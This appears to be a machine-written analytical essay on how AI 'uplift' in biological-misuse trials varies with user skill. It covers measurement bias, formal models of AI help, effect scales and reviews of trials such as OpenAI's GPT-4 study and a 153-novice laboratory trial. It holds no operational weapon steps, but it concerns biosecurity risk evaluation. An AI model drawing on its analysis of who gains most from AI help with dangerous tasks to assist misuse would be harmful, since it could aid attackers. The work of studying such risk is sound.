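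A regression on two or three characteristics in a control arm of several hundred people would have very little of this bias, because no one person's luck would move the predictions much. The bias grows with the number of characteristics and shrinks with the number of control participants. Hong and colleagues had 76 people in the control arm and a long survey that also covered confidence and perfectionism, so an index built from all the answers would have carried a real risk of bias. They tested characteristics one at a time instead. One of their statistical models includes a term for each participant's overall skill, but estimates it from the tasks the person completed during the trial. The term helps account for the correlation between one person's results on different tasks, but it would be a poor way to sort people into skill groups.

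The simplest remedy is to give everyone a separate test, without AI, before assignment. Luck in the trial's results doesn't affect the test score. The test takes time and may teach participants something, but these effects are equal in both arms. Researchers could also fit the regression on people from an earlier trial or a pilot.

If neither is available, researchers can predict each control participant's result from all the other control participants. In the example, each prediction comes from the one other control participant from the same town. That person's luck is independent, so half of the people predicted to fail will succeed, and the false pattern disappears. This leave-one-out method can create a small bias in the opposite direction, because leaving out a success lowers the average of the remaining results, so successful people get slightly lower predictions.

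Alternatively, researchers can split the control arm at random, fit the regression on one half, and compare the other half with the treatment arm. A trial with 76 control participants would then have only 38 for the comparison, and a different split would give a different answer. Researchers therefore repeat the split many times and average the results. They can't treat a hundred splits as a hundred trials, since every split reuses the same people. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) shows how to calculate the uncertainty of such averages, including in studies of how effects differ between participants in a randomised trial. It also covers cross-fitting, in which each part of the sample is used in turn for testing and the rest for fitting, so that no data goes unused. The theory assumes large samples, so its intervals may be unreliable with a few dozen people.

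### When everyone in the trial is a beginner

Even a perfect measure of skill is little help in finding how uplift varies with it if participants hardly differ. Suppose a trial admits only novices and finds an uplift of 6 points. The result would be the same whether the model gave trained users 20 points and experts 10, as in the earlier example, or gave both groups nothing. Statisticians call this problem restricted range, and adding more novices doesn't solve it.

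A trial of novices can compare complete beginners with people who have had a few days' practice, but it will give a poor estimate of how uplift varies with skill. Halving the spread of skill among participants doubles the standard error of the slope, so researchers need four times as many people for the same precision. A narrow range also makes the skill measure less reliable, because the real differences shrink while the noise stays the same. Suppose the standard deviation of true skill was 10 points in the group where the test had a reliability of 0.6. In a group with a standard deviation of 5, the test's reliability would be about 0.27, and the measured slope would be about 27% of the true one.

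A trial's sample can be restricted in ways the researchers did not intend. Hong and colleagues set out to recruit people with little laboratory experience, but many of their participants were university students, and those who took the reasoning test scored about 115 on average, compared with 100 in the general population. Their scores were also less spread out, so if the scores follow a bell curve, only about one participant in nine would fall below the population average. The trial therefore provides little information about how much a person of below-average reasoning gains from a model.

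Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said researchers sometimes choose a more uniform group on purpose, because less variation between people makes the average effect easier to detect and carefully chosen participants are less likely to drop out. Cost also restricts the range of participants. One interviewee used law students to study AI in legal work because practising lawyers were too expensive.

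## Why might AI access help novices more than experts, or the reverse?

A trial that measures skill well can show that a model raises novices' success rate by 6 percentage points and trained users' by 20, but not whether the same pattern will hold on a harder task or with next year's model. That depends on how the model helps. Several simple accounts of how it helps each give a different formula for the uplift among people with skill s, τ(s) = p₁(s) − p₀(s), where p₀(s) is their success rate without the model and p₁(s) is their success rate with it.

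### The model does the work for the user

Suppose people can either rely on their own skill or hand the task to the model, and always pick whichever is better. Let s be a person's own success rate and m the model's. This is the substitution account:

p₁(s) = max(s, m), so τ(s) = max(m − s, 0)

If the model's success rate m is 50%, someone whose unaided success rate s is 10% gains 40 points, someone at 40% gains 10, and someone at 70% gains nothing. Uplift falls in a straight line as skill rises, until it reaches zero at s = m. Everyone below that point ends up equally successful because the model does the work for them, but they don't become more skilled. *Tool and Trainer* (2025), a study of AI in cancer diagnosis, makes the same distinction: a novice with an AI tool can reach a better diagnosis without learning to diagnose new cases alone.

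If a model can do a task without a person, researchers can test the substitution account by checking whether novices with the model do as well as the model alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with either several AI models or the internet only. On one test, about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with the models. The models alone averaged 41.1%, so the result is almost exactly what the account predicts. Experts using only the internet scored 31.0%, so the account also predicts that experts would gain about 10 points from the models, compared with the novices' gain of 31. The study didn't give experts the models, so this prediction is untested.

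The account fit the results of other tests less well. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, about half the 49.2% that models scored alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. But some participants found questions from that exam posted in full online, which may explain part of their lead.

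In an experiment with a simpler task, people fell well short of fully substituting the AI's judgment for their own. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. Some of them saw an AI's estimate, which was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Without AI, people whose baseline accuracy was one standard deviation higher scored about 4.1 points higher. With AI, they scored about 2.5 points higher. Full substitution would have removed nearly all of this advantage, but access to the AI removed only about two-fifths. Of the people with AI, 68% did worse than they would have by copying its answers.

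### The task needs every step

Many tasks fail if any one step fails. Economists call this an O-ring process, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Michael Kremer modelled such processes in 1993. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes David Autor's inference from Kremer's model that when a machine makes some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

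Suppose a task has three hands-on steps and two knowledge steps, and a person's chance of success at each step doesn't depend on the others. Let H be the chance of getting all the hands-on steps right, K the chance of getting all the knowledge steps right without the model, and M the same chance with the model. In this multi-step account,

p₀ = H × K, p₁ = H × M, so τ = H × (M − K)

The knowledge a person gains from the model is multiplied by their hands-on skill. Here are four hypothetical people using a model that raises anyone's success rate to 0.9 on each knowledge step.

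| Person | Each hands-on step | Each knowledge step alone | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.24% | 2.19% | +1.9 points |
| Technician | 0.9 | 0.3 | 6.6% | 59.0% | +52.5 points |
| Expert with gaps | 0.9 | 0.6 | 26.2% | 59.0% | +32.8 points |
| All-round expert | 0.9 | 0.9 | 59.0% | 59.0% | 0 |

With the model's help, the novice still fails about 98 times in 100, because almost no one at that level can complete the hands-on steps. Even a perfect model (M = 1) would add only about 2.5 percentage points for the novice, because H is 0.027. The expert with gaps gains about 17 times as many points as the novice, although the model improves the novice's knowledge more. The technician gains the most points.

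If people are equally good at every step, with success rate s on each, the formula becomes τ(s) = s³(0.81 − s²) for s below 0.9. Uplift rises from 1.9 points at s = 0.3 to a peak of about 11 points at s = 0.7, then falls to zero at s = 0.9. But the table shows that a single skill score can hide large differences in uplift. A technician who is strong in one area and weak in the other would get a middling score, like someone who is average at everything, but would gain far more.

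*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) models workers who each do several tasks and hand a task to the technology only if the technology does it better. In this model, who gains most depends on how good the technology is compared with each worker, and on whether people who are good at one task also tend to be good at the others. The studies the paper reviews put the correlation between cognitive and manual skills between about −0.4 and 0.1. If laboratory work is similar, someone's knowledge of biology is a poor guide to how well they work with their hands.

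Recruitment can also change the correlation between two skills. Benzell and Myers show that if firms hire people of similar overall ability, workers within a firm who are better at one task will tend to be worse at the other, even if the two skills are positively correlated in the wider population. The same would happen in a trial that admitted only people with similar total scores on an entry test.

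Benzell and Myers also find that the gap between strong and weak workers can narrow and then widen as the technology improves. Something similar happens in the five-step example if the novice and the expert with gaps use the model for a knowledge step only when it is better at that step than they are.

| Model's success rate on each knowledge step | Novice's uplift | Uplift for the expert with gaps |
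| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +0.4 points | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.7 points | 0 |
| 0.7 | +1.1 points | +9.5 points |
| 0.8 | +1.5 points | +20.4 points |
| 0.9 | +1.9 points | +32.8 points |

A weak model helps only the novice. Once the model's success rate on each step passes about 0.61, the expert gains more than the novice, and the difference grows quickly as the rate rises. A developer whose trial of a weak model showed that only novices benefited would be wrong to expect the same of a stronger successor.

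The novice can again gain more than the expert if help extends to the hands-on steps, but in this example it has to cover all of them. If the novice also reached 0.9 on one hands-on step, the novice's uplift would be 6 points, and on two steps it would be 19. On all three, the novice would match the expert and gain 59 points, compared with the expert's 33.

Repeated attempts can also make the uplift larger for the novice than for the expert. If each person can try ten times, and each attempt is independent, the novice's chance of at least one success rises from 2.4% without the model to 19.8% with it, while the expert's rises from 95.2% to almost 100%. The uplift is 17 points for the novice and only 5 for the expert. Real attempts are not independent, since someone who misunderstands a step will probably misunderstand it again, and people have to notice that they failed before they try again.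 Still, the group with the larger uplift in a trial that allows one attempt could have the smaller uplift in a trial that allows many.

In two other papers, AI help with some steps can also change how the remaining steps are done. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation*, workers can spend the time they save on the remaining steps. If this raised the novice's success rate on each hands-on step from 0.3 to 0.4, overall success with the model would be 5.2% instead of 2.2%. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that the gain from AI depends on how many steps it does well and whether those steps are next to each other. A firm may even do best to give AI a step that people do better, if it falls between steps that AI does.

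Results from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial are compatible with the multi-step account. The treatment arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but 5.2% of it (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the control arm (five people). These numbers are too small to show whether the model raised completion slightly, lowered it or made no difference. But for novices, the account predicts a gain in completion that a trial of this size would be unlikely to detect, even if the model helped at the earlier steps.

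### The model adds a fixed amount of skill

In the latent-skill account, each person has an underlying level of skill that researchers can't observe directly, and the model adds the same amount to everyone's. Success depends on skill through a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0% and 100%:

p₀(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), p₁(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s + δ)))

Here s is skill measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds (the success rate divided by the failure rate), so a skill of 0 means a success rate of 50%. The constant δ is the skill that the model adds. The results for δ = 1.5 are as follows.

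| Skill without the model | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 1.8% | 7.6% | +5.8 points |
| −0.75 | 32% | 68% | +36 points |
| 2 | 88% | 97% | +9 points |

People in the middle gain the most percentage points because the curve is steepest at 50%. Adding 1.5 logits to someone at −4 still leaves them near the bottom, while someone at 2 has little room to improve. The gain is largest when skill starts as far below 0 as it ends above it, which happens at s = −δ/2, or −0.75 here.

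This also means that a better model moves the largest gain towards weaker users. The person who gains most would have succeeded alone 32% of the time when δ = 1.5, 18% when δ = 3, and about 5% when δ = 6.

Task difficulty matters just as much as skill. A harder task lowers everyone's chance of success, as if they had less skill. Suppose a harmful task is 3.25 logits harder than its safe stand-in.

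| | Novice | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-in task | 32% to 68% (+36 points) | 88% to 97% (+9 points) |
| Harmful task | 1.8% to 7.6% (+6 points) | 22% to 56% (+34 points) |

A trial on the stand-in task would suggest that the model mainly helps novices, but on the harmful task it would mainly help experts. Researchers often have to choose stand-ins that are easier than the real task, so if this account is right, their trials will tend to overstate how much novices gain compared with experts.

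### Who can tell when the model is wrong?

All three accounts assume that access to a model never makes anyone less successful. But people follow wrong advice, and those with more knowledge should be better at spotting it. Hong and colleagues suggest that models do better on benchmarks than in the hands of novices partly because novices may not recognise an incorrect answer or know what to ask next. In their trial, the models often gave wrong information about which materials to use for one task. The treatment arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control arm, but was right about as often.

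Suppose a model's advice is correct with probability q. The user follows it unless they notice a mistake, and then falls back on their own ability, s. If they notice a fraction d of the mistakes and never reject good advice, their success rate with the model is

p₁ = q + (1 − q) × d × s

Suppose q is 60%.

| User | Success alone | Share of mistakes noticed | Success with the model | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
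| Novice | 10% | 10% | 60.4% | +50 points |
| Expert who trusts the model completely | 80% | 0% | 60% | −20 points |
| Expert who notices half the mistakes | 80% | 50% | 76% | −4 points |
| Expert who notices most mistakes | 80% | 90% | 88.8% | +9 points |

Here the expert can lose 20 points or gain 9, depending on how well they check the advice, whereas under the substitution account they would gain nothing. They need to notice about 63% of the mistakes to break even. The novice gains 50 points without checking well, because even unreliable advice is better than what they would do alone. So the ability to spot mistakes favours skilled people, but it doesn't guarantee that they gain more than novices.

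General expertise may not be enough to notice an AI's mistakes. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, researchers gave highly qualified management consultants a familiar kind of business problem, chosen to be beyond the abilities of GPT-4, the strongest model available in mid-2023. They solved it correctly 84% of the time without AI, 71% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. This was one task and an old model, but it shows that experienced people can do worse with AI in their own field.

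Gains from AI also depend on calibration, which Caplin and colleagues measured as how closely people's average confidence matched their accuracy. Among people of equal ability, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 1.4 points more from the AI. Overconfident people lost out when the AI was right, because they overruled it, and underconfident people lost out when it was wrong. Weaker participants also tended to be worse calibrated, so they gained less than their low ability alone would predict.

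Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a similar pattern among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Gains from AI were 0.7 points smaller for each standard deviation of extra accuracy and 0.5 points larger for each standard deviation of better calibration. However, the average gain was only 0.5 points, and neither relationship was statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists. Both studies suggest that a trial should measure participants' skill and confidence before assignment.

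Scepticism about a model's advice helps only if people reject more of the bad advice than the good, which is hard for someone who knows much less than the model. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

Double counting AI advice may also harm experts more than novices. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat AI advice as independent evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. Weak AI makes these people worse off because they give its advice too much weight. The more their knowledge overlaps with the AI's, the better the AI has to be before it helps. Experts probably share more knowledge with an AI than novices do, so they may need a better one to benefit.

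In the multi-step account, these differences mean that M varies from person to person. If a model took experts to 0.9 on each knowledge step but novices to only 0.6, the novices' uplift would fall from 1.9 points to 0.7.

### "Who gains most" depends on the scale

So far uplift has been a difference in success rates, known as the risk difference. Medical researchers, who coined the term, use "risk" for the probability of any outcome, including a good one. They also use two ratios:

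- risk difference = p₁ − p₀
- risk ratio = p₁ / p₀
- odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here are all three for the earlier example with novices, trained users and experts.

| Group | Without the model | With the model | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 2% | 8% | +6 points | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Trained users | 20% | 40% | +20 points | 2.0 | 2.7 |
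| Experts | 60% | 70% | +10 points | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Trained users gain most and novices least by the risk difference, but novices gain most and experts least by either ratio. All of these rankings are correct, and a larger trial would not make them agree.

The direction of the interaction between skill and model access also depends on the scale. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the formula for each scale. For novices and trained users, the interaction on the additive scale is 20 − 6 = +14 points, so training is associated with a larger effect. On the multiplicative scale it is 2.0 / 4.0 = 0.5, where 1 would mean no interaction, so training is associated with an effect half as large.

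Even a finding that uplift does not vary with skill holds only on a particular scale. If the model had raised novices' success rate from 2% to 8% and trained users' from 20% to 26%, the risk difference would be 6 points for both groups, but the risk ratios would be 4.0 and 1.3. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that if a treatment and another characteristic both affect the outcome, the treatment's effect must vary with that characteristic on at least one of these two scales.

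Researchers usually analyse yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, which tests for interactions on the odds-ratio scale. If the latent-skill account is right, the test will find no interaction, because the odds ratio is 4.5 for everyone when δ is 1.5. But the uplift will still range from about 6 to 36 percentage points among the people in the table. A report that "the effect did not differ by skill" could leave out the difference that a safety team needs to know about.

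An odds ratio is also easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as "4.16× more accurate" than those without, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by about 12 points, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies when success is rare, but the difference grows as success becomes more common. If accuracy had started at 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean a rise to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

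### When does a difference survive every scale?

If a model helps novices and harms experts, it does so on every reasonable scale. Changing the scale stretches some differences in success rates and squeezes others, but it keeps the rates in the same order, so if p₁ is above p₀ on one scale, it is above p₀ on all of them. The reversal in the tamoxifen trial, where the better therapy differed between groups of patients, therefore doesn't depend on the choice of scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes the same point in genetics and contrasts such reversals with interactions that appear on one scale and vanish on another.

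The same reasoning covers two other cases. If a model has no effect on one group and helps another, the effect is zero for the first group and positive for the second on every scale. If one group goes from 20% to 40% while another goes from 25% to 35%, the first group gains more on every scale, because its range contains the other's. In the three-group example, the ranges of 2–8%, 20–40% and 60–70% don't overlap, so for each group there is a scale on which it gains the most.

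These rules apply to true success rates. If experts in a trial did slightly worse with the model, the difference may be due only to chance, and changing the scale won't correct for that.

### Which scale suits expected harm?

Estimating the expected harm requires the number of extra successes, which is the number of people who try multiplied by the risk difference. If 1,000 people from each of the three groups attempted the task, the model would add 60 successes among novices, 200 among trained users and 100 among experts. The novices' risk ratio of 4 isn't enough to calculate their extra successes, because a rise from 2 in 100,000 to 8 in 100,000 is also fourfold but adds only 6 successes per 100,000 attempts.

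Epidemiologists have reached the same conclusion about disease. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* cites Kenneth Rothman and others for the view that interactions are more meaningful on the additive scale, although the regressions epidemiologists usually run test for them on the multiplicative scale.

The best argument for ratios is that they may carry over better from a trial to the real world. Suppose the real version of the five-step task has a sixth step that the model doesn't help with and that novices complete one time in ten. Success rates with and without the model both fall to a tenth of what they were. The risk ratio stays at 9, but the risk difference falls from 1.9 points to 0.19. Someone who carried the risk difference over from the trial would overestimate the uplift tenfold.

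*Annual Research Review*, a paper on the development of conditions such as autism, similarly recommends the additive scale for public health and the multiplicative scale for studying mechanisms that work in successive stages. A safety team could use both by estimating the ratio in the trial, applying it to a realistic guess at the success rate without the model, and reporting the resulting risk difference. The guess may be very uncertain, but carrying the risk difference over from the trial assumes that the extra steps don't matter.

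The choice between a risk ratio and an odds ratio matters most for skilled users. If a model has a risk ratio of 4 and an odds ratio of 4.3 for novices, then for people who would succeed 20% of the time alone, the risk ratio predicts 80% success with the model and the odds ratio predicts 52%. For people who start at 0.1%, both predict about 0.4%.

### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

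Suppose a trial finds that a model raises novices' success rate from 2% to 8%. All three accounts can fit this result, but they predict different effects for people who are more likely than novices to succeed without the model.

| Account | Novices (2% alone) | Trained users (20% alone) | Experts (60% alone) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substitution | +6 points | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-step | +6 points | +20 points | +10 points |
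| Latent skill | +6 points | +32 points | +26 points |

The multi-step row assumes that the model gives everyone an 80% chance of getting the knowledge steps right, compared with 20%, 40% and 69% for the three groups without it. Different assumptions would change the numbers in that row. The substitution and latent-skill rows follow directly from the novices' result, so a trial that included even one skilled group could count strongly against one of them.

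The two accounts also differ on how much skill matters within each arm. Under the substitution account, skill stops mattering among people who rely on the model. Under the latent-skill account, the odds of success rise with skill equally steeply in both arms. In Hong and colleagues' cell-culture task, each standard deviation of reasoning ability multiplied the odds of success by 1.95 in the control arm and 1.84 in the treatment arm. These similar ratios look more like the latent-skill account, but the 95% intervals were 1.11 to 3.44 and 0.94 to 3.62, so the true values could be quite different.

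To test the multi-step account, researchers could measure each step separately and give everyone a correct starting point for it, which avoids the bias of comparing only the people who got that far. If the account is right, AI access should produce large gains on the knowledge steps and none on the hands-on steps. Once models handle the knowledge steps well, further improvements in the models should help novices little, whereas under the latent-skill account novices should keep improving as models do. A developer could check this by repeating the same trial with successive models and similar novices.

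Researchers could test who notices mistakes by planting errors in some of the AI's advice on a harmless task and recording who follows the flawed advice. If experts reject the planted errors and novices don't, the gap between them should shrink as models make fewer mistakes.

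## What have trials on misuse-related tasks found about differences between users?

Only one of the trials described below measured the effect of AI access separately for less trained users and for experts, and its organisers gave the two groups different versions of the model. Most of the others tested only novices or only experts, and one compared novices who had AI with experts who did not. All these trials concern biology, so they don't show how uplift varies among people attempting cyberattacks.

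### Students and experts with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, the researchers randomly assigned 25 people to use GPT-4 and the internet and the other 25 to use only the internet. Participants had up to five hours to answer five research questions, one about each stage of creating a biological threat. Each question concerned a different process so that nobody could piece the answers together. Specialists who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10.

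| Average gain from GPT-4, out of 10 | Students | Experts | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | +0.25 | +0.88 | 0.63 |
| Completeness | +0.41 | +0.82 | 0.41 |

The experts' gain in accuracy was three and a half times the students', but no gain was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they ran. According to a footnote, the difference in accuracy would have been significant if they had tested only total accuracy. The gap between the two groups' gains is even less certain than either gain, because it combines the uncertainty in both.

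A larger trial with the same design would still not show that expertise made GPT-4 more useful. The experts used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version, which sometimes refused. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The gap in accuracy is therefore the sum of two differences:

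τ(experts, research version) − τ(students, standard version) = [τ(experts, standard) − τ(students, standard)] + [τ(experts, research) − τ(experts, standard)]

The first bracket is the difference between what experts and students gain from the same model. The second is the extra gain experts get from a version that doesn't refuse. The trial measured only the total, 0.63 points. If that extra gain was 0.63 points, students and experts would have gained equally from the standard version. If it was larger, students would have gained more from the standard version than experts.

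OpenAI restricted the research-only version to vetted experts for security reasons, so it could not have given that version to the students. But it could have added a group of 25 experts with the standard version, which would have separated the effect of expertise from the effect of the model version. The standard version would also have been closer to what an expert outside the company could use.

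The students may not have been typical. Their median age was 25, and they were more educated and experienced than the researchers had expected. Around half of them used language models every day, compared with very few of the experts. The researchers found no effect of language model use on accuracy, though there were few people at each level of use. Because the student group was unusual, they don't draw strong conclusions from any comparison between students and experts.

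The marking scheme may also have favoured the experts. A participant who missed an early step got no points for the more advanced steps in that part of the answer, so a student who got the basics wrong would have gained no marks from GPT-4's help with those steps. This resembles the multi-step account, in which help with one part of a task is worth little to someone who fails another part.

A safety team may care more about how many people reach a high score than about the average. The researchers treated 8 out of 10 as a level of concern. More experts reached it with GPT-4 than without, but the increase was not statistically significant. Very few people scored 9 or 10 on any question except one.

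### Teams and small trials

In the same month, RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a trial in which small groups planned a biological attack with or without a language model. Its researchers concluded that the models did not increase the risk of such an attack. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, contrasts these groups with the individuals in OpenAI's trial and argues that the conclusions of both trials may be overstated. RAND, for example, tested only the groups' ability to write a plan.

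A team's uplift also depends on the mix of skills in it. Suppose that a team of three solves a problem if any member does, and that a model raises each novice's chance from 10% to 40% and an expert's from 60% to 70%. If the members work independently, a team of three novices goes from 27% to 78%, a gain of 51 points. A team of two novices and an expert goes from 68% to 89%, a gain of 22 points. A trial of teams can therefore estimate uplift only for the mixes of people it includes.

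Developers have also run trials that were too small to divide by skill. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared seven AI companies, and its *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial by Anthropic and none by the others. Anthropic hired contractors, put them in groups of 8 to 10, and gave them up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They had either basic internet resources or the internet and a version of Anthropic's model Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans using a detailed rubric. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials of this kind as notable, and say it contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

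In a group of eight where half had biology training, researchers would be comparing four people with four others. The Los Alamos pilot was about as small, and it had no skilled group because Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited only people without biology laboratory experience.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 novices to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without instruction on five harmless tasks that together model the steps of making a virus. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks.

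| Outcome | Internet alone | Internet and AI | Difference in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
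| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Only nine people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for far more, expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The observed completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have reduced completion to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

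Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks using partial pooling, which estimates the effects together and pulls noisy estimates for single tasks towards the average of the others. They estimate that, on a typical task of this kind, AI access multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. For the core sequence, the same method gives a ratio of 1.32 rather than the observed 0.79, because it uses everyone's results on every task, not just those of the nine people who finished. The team did this analysis after seeing the data, and it assumes that the five tasks are similar enough to inform one another. It is reasonable evidence against a very large average effect of mid-2025 models on novices like these.

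The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, a task that people with AI finished about six days earlier on average. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it. That difference was statistically significant (P = 0.025), but the P value comes from a one-sided test for a benefit, and having AI could have affected who attended that many sessions.

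Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do laboratory work may teach beginners more than reading about it.

Hong and colleagues tested whether some novices gained more than others by looking for interactions between AI access and three participant characteristics. They could do this only for growing cells, because too few people completed the later tasks. The odds ratio for AI access on this task was about 1.8. The table below shows the factor by which that ratio changes for each standard deviation increase in a characteristic. A factor of 1 means no change.

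| Characteristic | Change in the odds ratio (95% interval) | P-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning test | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 |
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 |
| Prior experience with AI | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 |

The researchers correctly conclude that they found no subgroup with a substantially different effect, but the intervals are wide enough to include very large differences. If everyone's success rate without AI were the internet arm's 55.3%, the estimate and the two ends of its interval would imply the following gains for people one standard deviation below and above the average in biology experience.

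| Change in the odds ratio | Gain for the less experienced | Gain for the more experienced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.34 (low end) | +31 points | −12 points |
| 0.68 (estimate) | +21 points | +5 points |
| 1.36 (high end) | +7 points | +20 points |

At one end of the interval, AI greatly helps less experienced users and harms more experienced ones. At the other end, more experienced users gain about three times as much as less experienced ones. The data can't rule out either pattern, or an equal effect for everyone (P = 0.27).

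All three factors are below 1, which would fit a model that helps weaker novices most. The evidence is weak, though, because each interval includes 1 and all three tests used the same 153 people, so the results are not independent. Participants also reported their earlier AI experience only after the trial had begun, which may have affected their answers.

The test for an interaction between AI access and reasoning ability uses odds ratios, so it can show no interaction even when AI raises success rates by different numbers of percentage points. In the internet arm, each standard deviation of reasoning ability multiplied the odds of success by 1.95. If AI multiplied everyone's odds by 1.8, the success rate would rise from about 71% to 81% for people one standard deviation above average, and from about 39% to 53% for those one standard deviation below. The test would correctly show no interaction,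 although the weaker group would gain 14 percentage points and the stronger group 10.

Even precise estimates would have described differences only among beginners. On a 30-point scale of biology experience, the internet arm averaged 4.4 and the AI arm 5.0, with a standard deviation of less than 5, and 84% of participants scored 10 or less. These data can't show how much a trained laboratory worker would have gained.

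### Why so few novices assembled the DNA

Hong and colleagues' results started a debate about what had held the novices back. Better models might help a lot if the models had given the novices bad advice, but little if the novices lacked hands-on skill. To investigate, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues read the AI arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA-assembly task. They did this work for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, and reported it in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). Before starting laboratory work on this task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list and a suitable method, which they could do entirely at a computer.

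| Stage of the task | People in the AI arm |
| --- | --- |
| Assigned to AI | 77 |
| Asked for materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly because their requests included the right pieces, but many of them had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. If all 56 had started the laboratory work correctly, the success rate would be 12 in 56, or 21%, which would suggest that the practical work was the main obstacle. With 29 as the denominator, the rate is 41%.

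The 41% comes only from the AI arm, so it doesn't measure the AI's effect. In the internet arm, 14 of 76 people completed the same task, slightly more than in the AI arm, but the reanalysis doesn't show how many people in that arm chose the right pieces and method. If 28 did, their success rate at the practical stage would be 50%, higher than the AI arm's 41%. If 40 did, it would be 35%.

Tracing the internet arm in the same way still wouldn't solve the problem, because the 29 people are not a random sample of the AI arm. They chose correctly after weeks of using the models, and the people who managed that may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know whether those who chose wrongly would have failed later anyway, which is why they say the rate "could be as high as" 41%. If all 77 people had received the right pieces and method, the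 success rate could have been anywhere from 16% (12 of 77), if the other 48 would all have failed, to 78% (60 of 77), if all 48 would have succeeded.

The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues gives better evidence about the models' advice. It found that 2026 models avoid several serious errors in the advice that participants received in 2025, and that the older models performed much worse on badly written questions. In the multi-step account, the novices' chance of getting the knowledge steps right with AI was therefore lower than the models' benchmark scores suggested. If newer models depend less on how well a question is written, they may help novices more than the 2025 models did. The gap between novices and experts would then narrow only if experts gained less from the same improvement.

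### Novices who outscored experts

Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups of biology novices for a trial of computer-based tasks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions. Another 47, who could program and had science or engineering backgrounds, did coding tasks and a long virology exercise. Both groups used several AI models in one condition and only the internet in the other.

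The two groups worked on different tasks, so any difference in their uplift could come entirely from the tasks rather than from technical background. Even within the technical group, the effect varied greatly between tasks. On one coding task, average scores were 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without. On the virology exercise, they were 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without, possibly because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper.

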